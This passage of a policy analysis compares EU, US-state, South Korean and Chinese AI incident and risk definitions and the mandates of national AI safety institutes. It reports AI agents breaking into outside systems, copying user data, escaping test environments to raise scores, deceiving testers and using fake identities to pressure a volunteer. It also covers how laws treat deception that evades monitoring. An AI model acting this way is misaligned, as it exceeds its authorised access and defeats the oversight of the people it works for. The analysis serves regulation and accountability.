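A program that schedules deliveries is harder to classify. Suppose it meets its targets by sending robots down the aisles when the most workers are there. If it failed, the deliveries would be late and nobody would get hurt. It increases the risk of injury only when it works, so on a literal reading of the definition it isn't a safety component.

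This definition is closest to the reliability view. The duties that follow from it are broader because providers of high-risk systems must manage foreseeable risks in normal use as well as after a fault. Singhal notes that deployers must also follow the instructions and assign human oversight to people with enough competence and authority. These duties fit the system view, but they don't apply to the scheduling program unless it qualifies as high-risk.

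### Serious incidents

Under the Act, an AI system's "incident or malfunctioning" is serious if it causes any of these results, even indirectly:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An "incident" doesn't seem to require that anything break, but the Act doesn't define the word. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers high-risk systems, describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, which would exclude a model that does exactly what its developers planned. However, the draft's examples include "unexpected system behaviour" and a recruitment system that rejects candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The recruitment system might be working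 as its developers specified.

Under the draft, an AI system can cause harm indirectly, for example when a doctor misses an illness because the system wrongly classified the patient as low-risk. But the draft excludes incidents that result from users' unexpected errors. A system safety engineer would be wary of this exclusion, because a badly designed screen or an excessive workload can cause an error that the provider calls unexpected.

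The draft also defines severity strictly. Damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A disruption of infrastructure is irreversible if, for example, a facility has to be rebuilt or essential records are permanently lost. A cyberattack that stopped a railway for a day might therefore not qualify unless it also hurt someone.

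The clause on fundamental rights doesn't include the word "serious". The Commission proposes to count only breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that required no action.

### Whether companies must report intrusions and near misses

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

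The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer might argue that it doesn't cover an unreleased model that breaks into a company's systems during a test. The definition of a serious incident also requires actual harm, so a model's escape might not qualify if the model was stopped before it caused any.

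*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own messages. OpenAI may not have been legally required to report the incident, because nobody died, infrastructure kept running, and no published account identified a breach of fundamental-rights law. The Commission confirmed that it had received a serious incident report, but not which provision OpenAI had filed it under.

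Hennis, who writes for a training company, suggests that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models made it easier to file incident reports. The code, which OpenAI has signed, states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also mentions "near misses" in three places, for example as a reason for a developer to reassess its safety framework, while the AI Act doesn't mention them at all.

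The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls an event an "AI incident" if it causes harm and an "AI hazard" if it could. Engineers learn from both. A definition limited to actual harm would have excluded the test engineer's discovery of the Mars lander's flaw, even though it helped prevent another crash.

### Systemic risk

The third part of the Act deals with "systemic risk", which is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread widely through the products and services that use the models.

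This definition is closest to the decision view, because it starts from what a model can do and doesn't require a malfunction. Under the code of practice, developers are to assess four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the definition is also partly systemic in the engineers' sense, because consequences are measured across society under the Act.

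"High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, so a model can fall below it without becoming safer if competitors release more capable ones. The most advanced models would meet it even if all models were harmless.

### Which EU duties apply now

The Digital Omnibus delayed most of the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

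| Date | Duties that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, including risk assessment and incident reports for those with systemic risk |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems used in sensitive areas, such as jobs, loans and benefits |
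| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for high-risk systems meant for public authorities that were already on the market when the rules began |

Only one of the three main sets of duties, the set for general-purpose models, is in effect in December 2026. The rule on reporting incidents with high-risk systems formally began in August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Until then, the reporting rule probably has little or no practical effect.

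The European Union also moved machinery, including warehouse robots, out of the main part of the AI Act. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. The definition of a safety component still determines which machines these requirements cover.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines by the computation used to train them. The law focuses on "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

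- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

All three fit the decision view. A faulty model that caused a hundred car crashes would not pose a catastrophic risk under this definition unless it also did one of these things, no matter how many people died.

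SB 53 separately defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model also count, but only if they result in death or bodily injury. The last is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

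Deception is the only one of the four that doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. Legislators treated it as a warning sign, much as an engineer would treat the loss of a safety valve's position signal.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 counted a model's autonomous behaviour "other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. After negotiations with the governor, New York replaced these definitions with ones much closer to California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York. In California they have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

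### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it combines rules for how AI is used with rules for powerful models. The Act defines "high-impact" AI as AI that could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights in a listed area. These areas include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loans and decisions about who qualifies for public services.

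The Act sets separate safety duties for developers of AI trained with very large amounts of computation. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have arrangements to monitor and respond to accidents. Unlike California, South Korea doesn't limit these duties to a short list of catastrophes, so developers have more say over which harms to look for.

### China

China's AI Safety Governance Framework isn't a law. The law scholar Wen Yuheng calls it non-binding guidance, but says regulators can assess companies against it (interview in 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

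Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework came out in September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it refined the first version's risk categories and introduced principles for grading risks. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that it reflects growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

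TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* replaced the previous version in September 2026. It keeps three broad groups of risk: risks inherent in the technology, risks from its use, and wider effects on society. The inherent risks include poor reliability, bias, and models that acquire permissions without authorisation, deceive testers or refuse instructions. A separate box mentions models that broke out of test environments and entered real systems to improve their scores.

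The framework therefore includes all three views. Wen says the latest version puts more emphasis on agents because actions that begin in software can now have physical effects.

### Computing power as a stand-in for dangerous capability

Several laws use training compute, the number of calculations performed during training, to try to identify dangerous models before they cause harm. A model's capabilities are hard to measure and may not be known until after training, but developers can estimate compute beforehand from the size of the model and the amount of training data.

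Training a standard language model takes roughly six calculations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or part of a word). Two of the six produce a prediction, and the other four determine how to adjust the parameters. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ calculations. That is above the EU's threshold but below those of California, New York and South Korea.

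| Law or framework | Main trigger | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Safety component, sensitive use or high-impact capabilities | More than 10²⁵, which creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model, with more duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | More than 10²⁶ |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | More than 10²⁶ |
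| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Listed high-impact use, or compute with other conditions | 10²⁶ |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Use, level of intelligence and scale | None among these grading criteria |

Under EU law, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute. In California the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model below it doesn't qualify, however capable it is.

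One argument for compute thresholds is that computation is easier to check than a developer's opinion of its own model. Singhal describes computation as detectable and quantifiable, unlike data and algorithms. A high threshold also exempts small companies that couldn't afford a training run that large.

But compute is only loosely related to danger. Singhal cites evidence that relatively small models can match larger ones when their training data are specific enough. A small model trained on virus research could therefore be more dangerous than a much larger one trained on novels. Models that do more of their calculation after training pose a similar problem. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, outperformed many larger models.

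Better training methods also make a fixed threshold less effective over time. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today could be matched in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵. That is well below California's threshold and barely above the EU's. California officials must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, but legislators still have to adopt them.

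Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, but it is poor evidence that a model is safe. It also doesn't measure how people use the model, so it can't help with Cases A and B.

### The four cases under each law

The table applies the definitions to the four test cases. "Yes" means a law or framework addresses the type of harm, even if the relevant duties haven't begun.

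| Case | EU AI Act | California and New York | South Korea | China's Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a warehouse robot injures a worker | Mostly through machinery law | No | Probably not | Yes |
| B: a benefits model wrongly refuses eligible people | Yes, but individual errors may not be reportable | No | Yes | Yes, if the results are unfair or discriminatory |
| C: an agent breaks into a computer and nobody is injured | Yes for models with systemic risk, but reporting depends on the harm | As a risk to plan for, but probably not as an incident to report | Only if the model meets the compute and other conditions | Yes |
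| D: a model helps someone make a weapon | Yes for models with systemic risk | Only for certain weapons and catastrophic harm | Only if the model meets the compute and other conditions | Yes |

**Case A** is the most familiar kind of accident and the one that AI laws cover least. This gap matters less because machinery and workplace laws already protect the worker. South Korea's list of high-impact areas doesn't include ordinary warehouses. China's framework mentions smart warehousing and lists hardware faults, recognition errors and poor coordination between robots among the causes of accidents.

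Case B shows how much the choice of harms matters. If each of the 26,000 Dutch families wrongly accused of fraud had lost $40,000, the total would have exceeded California's $1 billion threshold. But the model would still not have posed a catastrophic risk under California's definition, because it didn't help with a weapon, commit an unsupervised crime or evade control.

In the EU, the benefits office would have duties because it uses AI to decide who gets public assistance. But those duties may not apply until August 2030 if the model was on the market before the rules began. An error that refused people at random might not count as a serious incident, because a breach of national benefits law isn't necessarily a breach of EU law on fundamental rights.

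In **Case C**, the 2026 intrusions probably weren't critical safety incidents under California's law, because nobody was injured and no public account suggests $1 billion in damage. This is the most surprising of the cases, since the same law requires large developers to consider cyberattacks without human oversight when they assess catastrophic risks. The law's deception clause might apply if a model hid a break-in from its developer, but Mythos 5 wrote openly about what it was doing. The first version of New York's law had a clause on autonomous behaviour that would have fitted these intrusions better.

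In the EU, whether an AI agent's intrusion is reportable may depend on what was on the computer. Claude Opus 4.7 copied user data during one intrusion. If an agent copied many Europeans' personal data, the intrusion might breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The same intrusion into a computer with no personal data might not be reportable, although the agent's behaviour would be equally worrying.

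Whether California's definition covers case D depends on the weapon. It includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill more than 50 people, but not help with a gun. It also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, which makes sense if the law is meant to cover only the risk that a model adds. China's framework covers malicious use more generally, and version 2.0 had already listed knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk.

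### Definitions that are too narrow or too wide

A legal definition of an AI incident can leave out harm that occurs when nothing malfunctions, as when a scheduling program fills crowded aisles with robots. A definition that requires actual injury can also miss early warnings, since a system may first show a dangerous tendency in a break-in that harms no one. Companies have little reason to look for problems they don't have to report, so regulators may not learn that the definition is too narrow.

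A definition can also be so wide that it sets no priorities. China's framework covers injuries to people, models that deceive testers, and other countries' export controls on chips. Export controls may matter to Chinese companies, but inspecting products such as robots can't reduce them. The framework's risk grades are meant to help set priorities, and Wen says safety requirements should become stricter as the risk increases.

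Suppose a regulator receives 20,000 reports a year, of which 20 need urgent action, but its staff can read only 2,000. If they choose at random, they will find about two urgent ones. A narrower definition of an incident might cut the total to 2,000 and exclude five urgent cases, but the staff could then read every report and find the other 15. The narrower definition works better here, even though it omits some serious harm. It would work less well if the five excluded cases were all of the same kind, such as intrusions without injury, because nobody would notice the pattern.

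Legislators can use different definitions for different duties. They could require companies to keep records of all near misses but report only the most serious ones, much as the EU's code of practice treats the two differently. They could also require developers to report specific warning signs even if nobody is hurt. California already does this for deception, and could extend it to a model's unauthorised entry into someone else's computer.

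## What national safety bodies are asked to cover

AI laws require incident reports, and someone has to receive them and decide what to do about them. Sector regulators have done this kind of work for decades, each covering a particular use of technology, such as aviation or nuclear power generation. AI safety institutes, the first of which Britain founded in 2023, study advanced models whatever people use them for.

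### Regulators responsible for a use

A nuclear inspector can deal with AI without defining it. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses sites, and its standard conditions require operators to justify changes to a plant that could affect safety. If an operator wants to use an AI model to detect wear in a pump from its sound, inspectors will treat it like any other change and ask what happens to the plant if the model misses a worn bearing. The office is also responsible for nuclear security, so it investigates false sensor readings whether a fault or an intruder caused them.

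Road regulators mostly look at how the whole vehicle behaves, just as the FAA examines software only as part of an aircraft. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The standard is the same whether a car runs on a neural network or on rules written by programmers.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether software is a medical device mainly by its intended use. A company generally needs the agency's permission to sell a model for reading X-rays, but doesn't need it to sell the same model for writing letters, even if some doctors show it X-rays. Because retraining a model can invalidate earlier tests, the FDA lets a manufacturer agree with it on a plan that specifies which changes the manufacturer will make and how it will test them. Changes within the plan need no new application.

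These authorities can treat AI as one more component because they already know which harms to look for. But none of the four regulators covers any of the four test cases as they stand. Case A, the warehouse robot, falls to workplace safety inspectors, whose remit is also defined by a particular use. The refused applicants in Case B have to rely on tribunals and courts, or on equality and data protection authorities if the refusals involved discrimination or misuse of personal data.

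Cases C and D don't belong to any sector. If the agent in Case C had broken into a nuclear site's computer, the nuclear regulator could have ordered the site's operator to close the security gap, but it has no authority over the agent's developer. In Case D, the police can investigate the person who wants a weapon, though perhaps only after the model has answered.

### Britain's institute and its change of name

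The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) contains the institute's first mandate. Ministers gave it a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and put both safety and security in its scope. Its tests were to cover four areas:

- what a model could do for people who intend harm, such as cybercriminals
- effects on society, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, bias and systemic discrimination
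- how easily someone could get around a model's safeguards
- loss of control, for example through models that deceive their operators or copy themselves.

Misuse and loss of control are the main concerns of the decision view. The work on society is closest to the system view, because ministers expected the institute to do part of it after deployment, using incident reports. They called the work on safeguards "system safety and security", but it mostly meant attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, which is a small part of what system safety engineers do.

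Bias was within the institute's scope, so Case B might have been too if an advanced model had made the decisions. But the institute was to concentrate on the most advanced AI, and a benefits office can refuse people unjustly using a very simple program.

Ministers also said the institute would not be a regulator, would not be responsible for decisions to release models, and would not designate any system as "safe". Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with that last restriction, because they think a model's safety depends on its use. Ministers had the more practical concern that tests might miss some of a model's capabilities or fail to show that its safeguards worked.

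At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the AI Security Institute announced grants for outside researchers to study "systemic AI safety", which it defines as work on the broader risks to society from deploying AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". In its example of a cyberattack, tests of a model measure how much the model would help the attacker, while systemic research looks at how vulnerable critical infrastructure is and how to protect it. Suggested subjects included health care, finance and changes in the labour market. The announcement draws explicitly on safety engineering, citing Dobbe's article on system safety.

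On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new mandate therefore dropped bias, which the 2023 paper had mentioned several times.

The AI Security Institute still covers loss of control. It now describes its work as evaluating risks to national security and public safety, and lists alignment and control among the solutions it is researching. It also still studies how chatbots persuade people, one of the social effects on the 2023 list. So the institute has "security" in its name but studies misaligned models, which Lin and colleagues would call a safety problem.

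Ministers could change the institute's mandate by announcement because it is a directorate of a government department and no statute fixes its remit. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, the government had still not decided in October 2026 whether a law on advanced AI should address future catastrophes or present harms.

### Three names for the American institute

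The US Commerce Department set up its AI Safety Institute within NIST after the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The institute's mission covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick gave it the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It was also to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI, track international competition, and resist foreign rules that would burden American companies, but its remit no longer included individual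 rights.

The centre remained part of NIST. NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would pay more attention to the potential of commercial systems but would still evaluate their safety and vulnerabilities.

Carvao (2025), writing at the Harvard Kennedy School, sees the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. This fairly describes the stated aims, but the centre's tests changed less. The centre was concerned about help with weapons, as in Case D, under both names.

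By November 2026 the body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

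The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the text. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the centre's work matches its mandate. A hospital choosing a model can't learn anything from unpublished tests either.

### Germany's institute

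Germany promised in Seoul in May 2024 to support the development of AI safety institutes, and decided two years later to set up its own. In 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of Claude Mythos after warning that the model could find vulnerabilities in operating systems. Britain's institute tested an early version. The German government did not initially get access, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026).

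On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, approved a German AI safety and security institute. At the same meeting, it discussed the Middle East and ordered a review of the laws on supplying the population and the armed forces in a crisis. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) find that the decision seems to be mainly about cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* has the same emphasis, with "Safety" in its headline and "Security" in its first sentence.

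#### Two agencies for two words

The institute began as a virtual body with staff from two agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers "security", and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), best known for regulating electricity, telecommunications and post, covers "safety". BNetzA probably got safety because Germany had already chosen it as the central authority for enforcing the EU's AI Act. BSI (2026) had praised the German bill implementing the Act for closely linking BNetzA's market surveillance with BSI's technical expertise. The institute's division between safety and security therefore follows one that officials had already made for a different purpose.

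The meaning of "safety" in this arrangement is less clear. DPA explained security as protection against cyberattacks, and safety as ensuring that models don't become dangerous for humanity. Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) described the institute's questions as how reliably an AI system works and how best to protect it from attack and misuse. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), which summarised the government's launch announcement of 31 August, mentioned cyber risks and, increasingly, loss of control.

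The division could be awkward in Case C. BSI would be interested in the break-in and BNetzA in the agent that exceeded its permissions, but both would need the same logs from the same developer. Case A would fall outside the institute's remit as DPA describes it, because a robot that injures a worker is neither a cyberattack nor a danger to humanity.

#### The unsettled scope

The government plans to expand the institute in a second stage but hasn't fully specified its scope. According to Pralle and colleagues, the institute is meant to assess the opportunities of advanced AI as well as the risks, and to share security-relevant findings with companies and civil society.

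The industry association Bitkom wants a narrow remit. Its *Deutsches AI Security Institut* (2026) lists offensive hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation, and would leave out labour, consumer protection, data protection and ethics because other bodies handle them. In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) contrasts this with a proposal from researchers at DFKI, a German AI research centre, to include privacy, human oversight, and AI in employment, health care, public services and law enforcement. Bitkom's version covers Cases C and D, and the researchers' version also covers Case B.

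Bitkom's concern about duplication is reasonable, since a second data protection authority would be wasteful. But the existing authorities may not have anyone who can test a large model. In CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, Kevin Baum, one of the researchers behind the wider concept, says he wants the institute to be an umbrella body connected to existing authorities, companies and researchers, rather than another separate centre. Its staff could then test a benefits model for the authority that handles the complaint.

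Another open question is which models to examine. If the institute looked only at general-purpose models that pose systemic risk under the AI Act, it would miss specialised ones that might be just as dangerous. Pralle and colleagues give the example of models trained on genomes, which could help someone design a pathogen. They also warn that defining advanced AI too broadly would give the institute's staff too much to cover.

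#### Why it is not a regulator

The government has said that the institute will not regulate anyone. The main argument for this is that developers don't have to show the institute their unreleased models, and may refuse if the information could lead to a penalty. Pralle and colleagues describe a possible case in which a developer voluntarily shares a test result, BNetzA learns of it through the institute, and BNetzA then asks the European Commission to use its enforcement powers. They suggest that the institute give the two agencies only general findings that don't concern a particular developer.

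That would protect access but make the findings less useful. Suppose the institute discovers that one company's agent hides break-ins from its users. A regulator who received only a general warning that some agents do this would not know which one to examine. Wählisch worries about this problem, and wants rules on which authority can demand a correction and when the institute must involve that authority. The two proposals conflict, because any duty to pass on a serious finding gives developers a reason to withhold access. A duty limited to a few severe dangers listed in advance would probably discourage them less.

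Wählisch also wants outside scrutiny of the institute's own tests, because the British institute's agents acted without authorisation on the live internet in July 2026. One agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. A body that tests dangerous models is operating a hazardous system, a risk the mandates rarely mention.

The legal form is undecided. Pralle and colleagues favour a company owned by the federal government, which could pay more than the civil service if legislators allowed it. Bitkom proposes at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that, about what Britain spends. Berlin hosts the first stage, and the state of Saarland still hopes to host the second.

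### Six other countries

Other governments have given similarly named bodies different sets of harms to cover. The table gives each mandate as the body's founders described it, except for South Korea, where the definition comes from the AI Basic Act.

| Country | What the mandate means by safety | Harms covered | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | A human-centred combination of safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency | Physical, psychological and economic harm, misuse of personal data, attacks | Office hosted by a government IT agency, not a regulator |
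| South Korea | Protecting people's lives, bodies and property from AI, and maintaining trust | Wide, with research on advanced models | Part of a state-funded research institute, with a basis in the AI Basic Act |
| Canada | No fixed definition; the aim is to understand and reduce the risks of advanced AI | Misuse such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and dangers from advanced systems | Government research programme, not a regulator |
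| France | "Evaluation and security" | Risks to national security, and unreliable models | Partnership of four existing bodies, with no legal identity of its own |
| India | "Safe and trusted" AI | Bias, deepfakes, loss of privacy | Network of research institutions under a government programme |
| Australia | "Upstream" risks from models and "downstream" harms to people | Dangerous capabilities and harm in actual use | Part of the industry department, advises regulators |

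South Korea's definition is close to the one in Guide 51, but it adds trust and leaves out the environment. India's institute covers bias, which Britain's dropped. France's founders avoided creating a separate institution and, as Wählisch notes, brought together expertise in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation. Australia's mandate comes closest to combining the system and decision views, because it explicitly covers both what a model can do and what happens to people when someone uses it.

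### Whether framing explains the mandates

There is only weak evidence that the framing of "safety" determines what public bodies do, although people who argue about the word's meaning often assume it does. The Japanese, Indian and original American institutes all had "safety" in their names but covered different lists of harms. Britain's institute kept its research on loss of control when it became a security institute, and its 2023 mandate had already included security.

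National security politics explains the choice of harms better. Cyberattacks and weapons stayed on the British and American lists through every change of name, while bias and individual rights disappeared. In Germany, a security council made the decision after a scare about hacking. Zinn (2026), writing for the German government's international website, presents the institute as part of the country's cyber defences. Kira's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a lobbying entry by a German centre that studies AI risks, had proposed a scientific institute on threats to national security more than a year earlier. National security politics doesn't explain India's choice of harms, or why Japan's definition includes fairness and privacy.

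Industrial policy accounts for some tasks that have little to do with preventing harm. The clearest examples are the American centre's instructions to track foreign competition and resist foreign regulation. In Germany, *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), a lobbying entry by the AI industry association KI Bundesverband, calls for an institute and also for Germany and Europe to build their own AI for cyber defence. British ministers hoped in 2023 that safer AI would lead to wider adoption, so economic aims were present before anyone removed "safety" from a name. But industrial policy alone would give governments little reason to keep testing whether domestic companies' models can help with weapons.

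The institutes lack legal powers mainly because they need companies' cooperation. Pralle and colleagues document this argument in the German debate, and developers have supported it by lobbying. OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, shows that the company favours creating a German institute and is offering its experience from abroad. However, the need for cooperation is also partly a result of lacking legal powers, since an institute with a legal right to see unreleased models would depend much less on goodwill. The need for cooperation also does not explain why British ministers, who already had sector regulators, wanted research to come before new rules.

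Framing may have had more influence on the decision to study models at all. A government worried about cyberattacks could instead have created a body to inspect power stations and hospitals for weaknesses. Once officials ask what a new model can do, they need access to it, and without a law they can get that access only from its developer. But there is a simpler explanation for the decision to study models too, which is that authorities already existed for power stations and hospitals, while nobody was responsible for the models.

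Britain's grants are the best evidence that ideas from safety engineering can affect what a safety body does. When the institute announced them, it cited work on system safety as a reason to look beyond the model. Neither national security nor company access required it to fund research on AI in education or the labour market. But the grants were for outside researchers, and ministers narrowed the institute's official focus within a year of the announcement.

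## The powers that safety bodies have and the powers proposed

Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model only if the developer agrees, whereas a sector regulator can insist on seeing what it regulates. In the autumn of 2026, politicians in Britain, the EU and the United States were debating whether to give AI bodies similar powers.

The table shows who held seven such powers over the most advanced models in December 2026.

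| Power | UK AI Security Institute | European Commission | US federal bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the system | If the developer agrees | Can demand it | If the developer agrees |
| Evidence before release | Cannot require it | Developers must assess risks but need no approval | Cannot require it |
| Independent checking | Tests what developers share | Can test models or appoint experts to do so | Test what developers share |
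| Incident reports | Cannot require them | Developers must report serious incidents | No general duty to report |
| Investigation | No legal powers | Can demand documents and answers | Can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices |
| Recall or halt | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None specific to AI |
| Training and internal use | None | Indirect and disputed | None specific to AI |

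The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began. Its AI Office can ask a developer for documents and, if they are not enough, test the model through the developer's online service or examine the source code. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

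### Access to the system

A US federal aviation inspector with the right credentials can sit in an airliner's cockpit and watch the crew work. Watching a model do ordinary work would reveal much less about harmful decisions, which may appear only in unusual situations. People who hold the decision view therefore want inspectors to examine the model before release, with its filters off, as well as its written reasoning and training records.

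The British institute has had trouble getting even basic access to models. A 2024 parliamentary report, described by Rowe in *MPs on AI*, found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that access resumed after 17 days, but that the institute can no longer count on it.

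Legislation would only partly solve this problem. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) points out that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the advanced models. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then decide not to sell it there.

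### Evidence before release

Before the FAA approves a large new airliner, the manufacturer has to show that everyone on board could get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. American car makers face a less strict system, in which they certify their own vehicles and the road safety agency tests some of them later. This is easier to accept because most car defects injure a few people at a time, and the maker can still repair the other cars.

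On the decision view, advanced models are more like airliners, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might do so before anyone noticed the danger. But an airliner's evacuation test has a clear pass mark, which anyone can check with a stopwatch. A model may recognise that it is being tested, so an approval system would also need other evidence, such as a safety case, and someone would have to decide how much was enough.

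A model can be released without approval from the British institute or the Commission. Computer Weekly reports that Britain's communications, data protection and equality regulators can't refuse or pre-approve AI products either. Their powers apply to particular uses.

### Independent checking

Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work full-time at nuclear power plants. A plant's owner must give them an office and the same access that employees have, and must not warn staff that an inspector is coming. Inspectors normally stay at a site for no more than seven years, so that they don't become too close to the company.

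In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes something similar for AI. He wants evaluators inside AI companies to have "employee-like access", and says Anthropic has begun working with some. On the decision view, such access matters because outsiders who see only a finished model can't tell what its training rewarded. Testers who received only Claude Mythos 5, for example, would not have known that Anthropic had left out the training tasks that rewarded accepting failure.

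The evaluators at Anthropic are there by invitation, which also affects what they can publish. When the British prime minister appeared before MPs on 30 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A company may have good security reasons to remove details, but at a nuclear plant the regulator publishes the inspection reports, so the owner doesn't have the final say.

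The FAA delegated much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. These employees knew the aircraft well, but they had a conflict of interest because Boeing paid their salaries and wanted the plane approved.

### Incident reporting

In Britain and the EU, pilots, aircraft engineers and air traffic controllers have 72 hours to report an event that endangered an aircraft or could have done so. The law generally protects them from punishment for honest mistakes they report, so regulators learn about near misses as well as crashes.

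Since many customers may be running the same model, the decision view supports both faster reports and reports of dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

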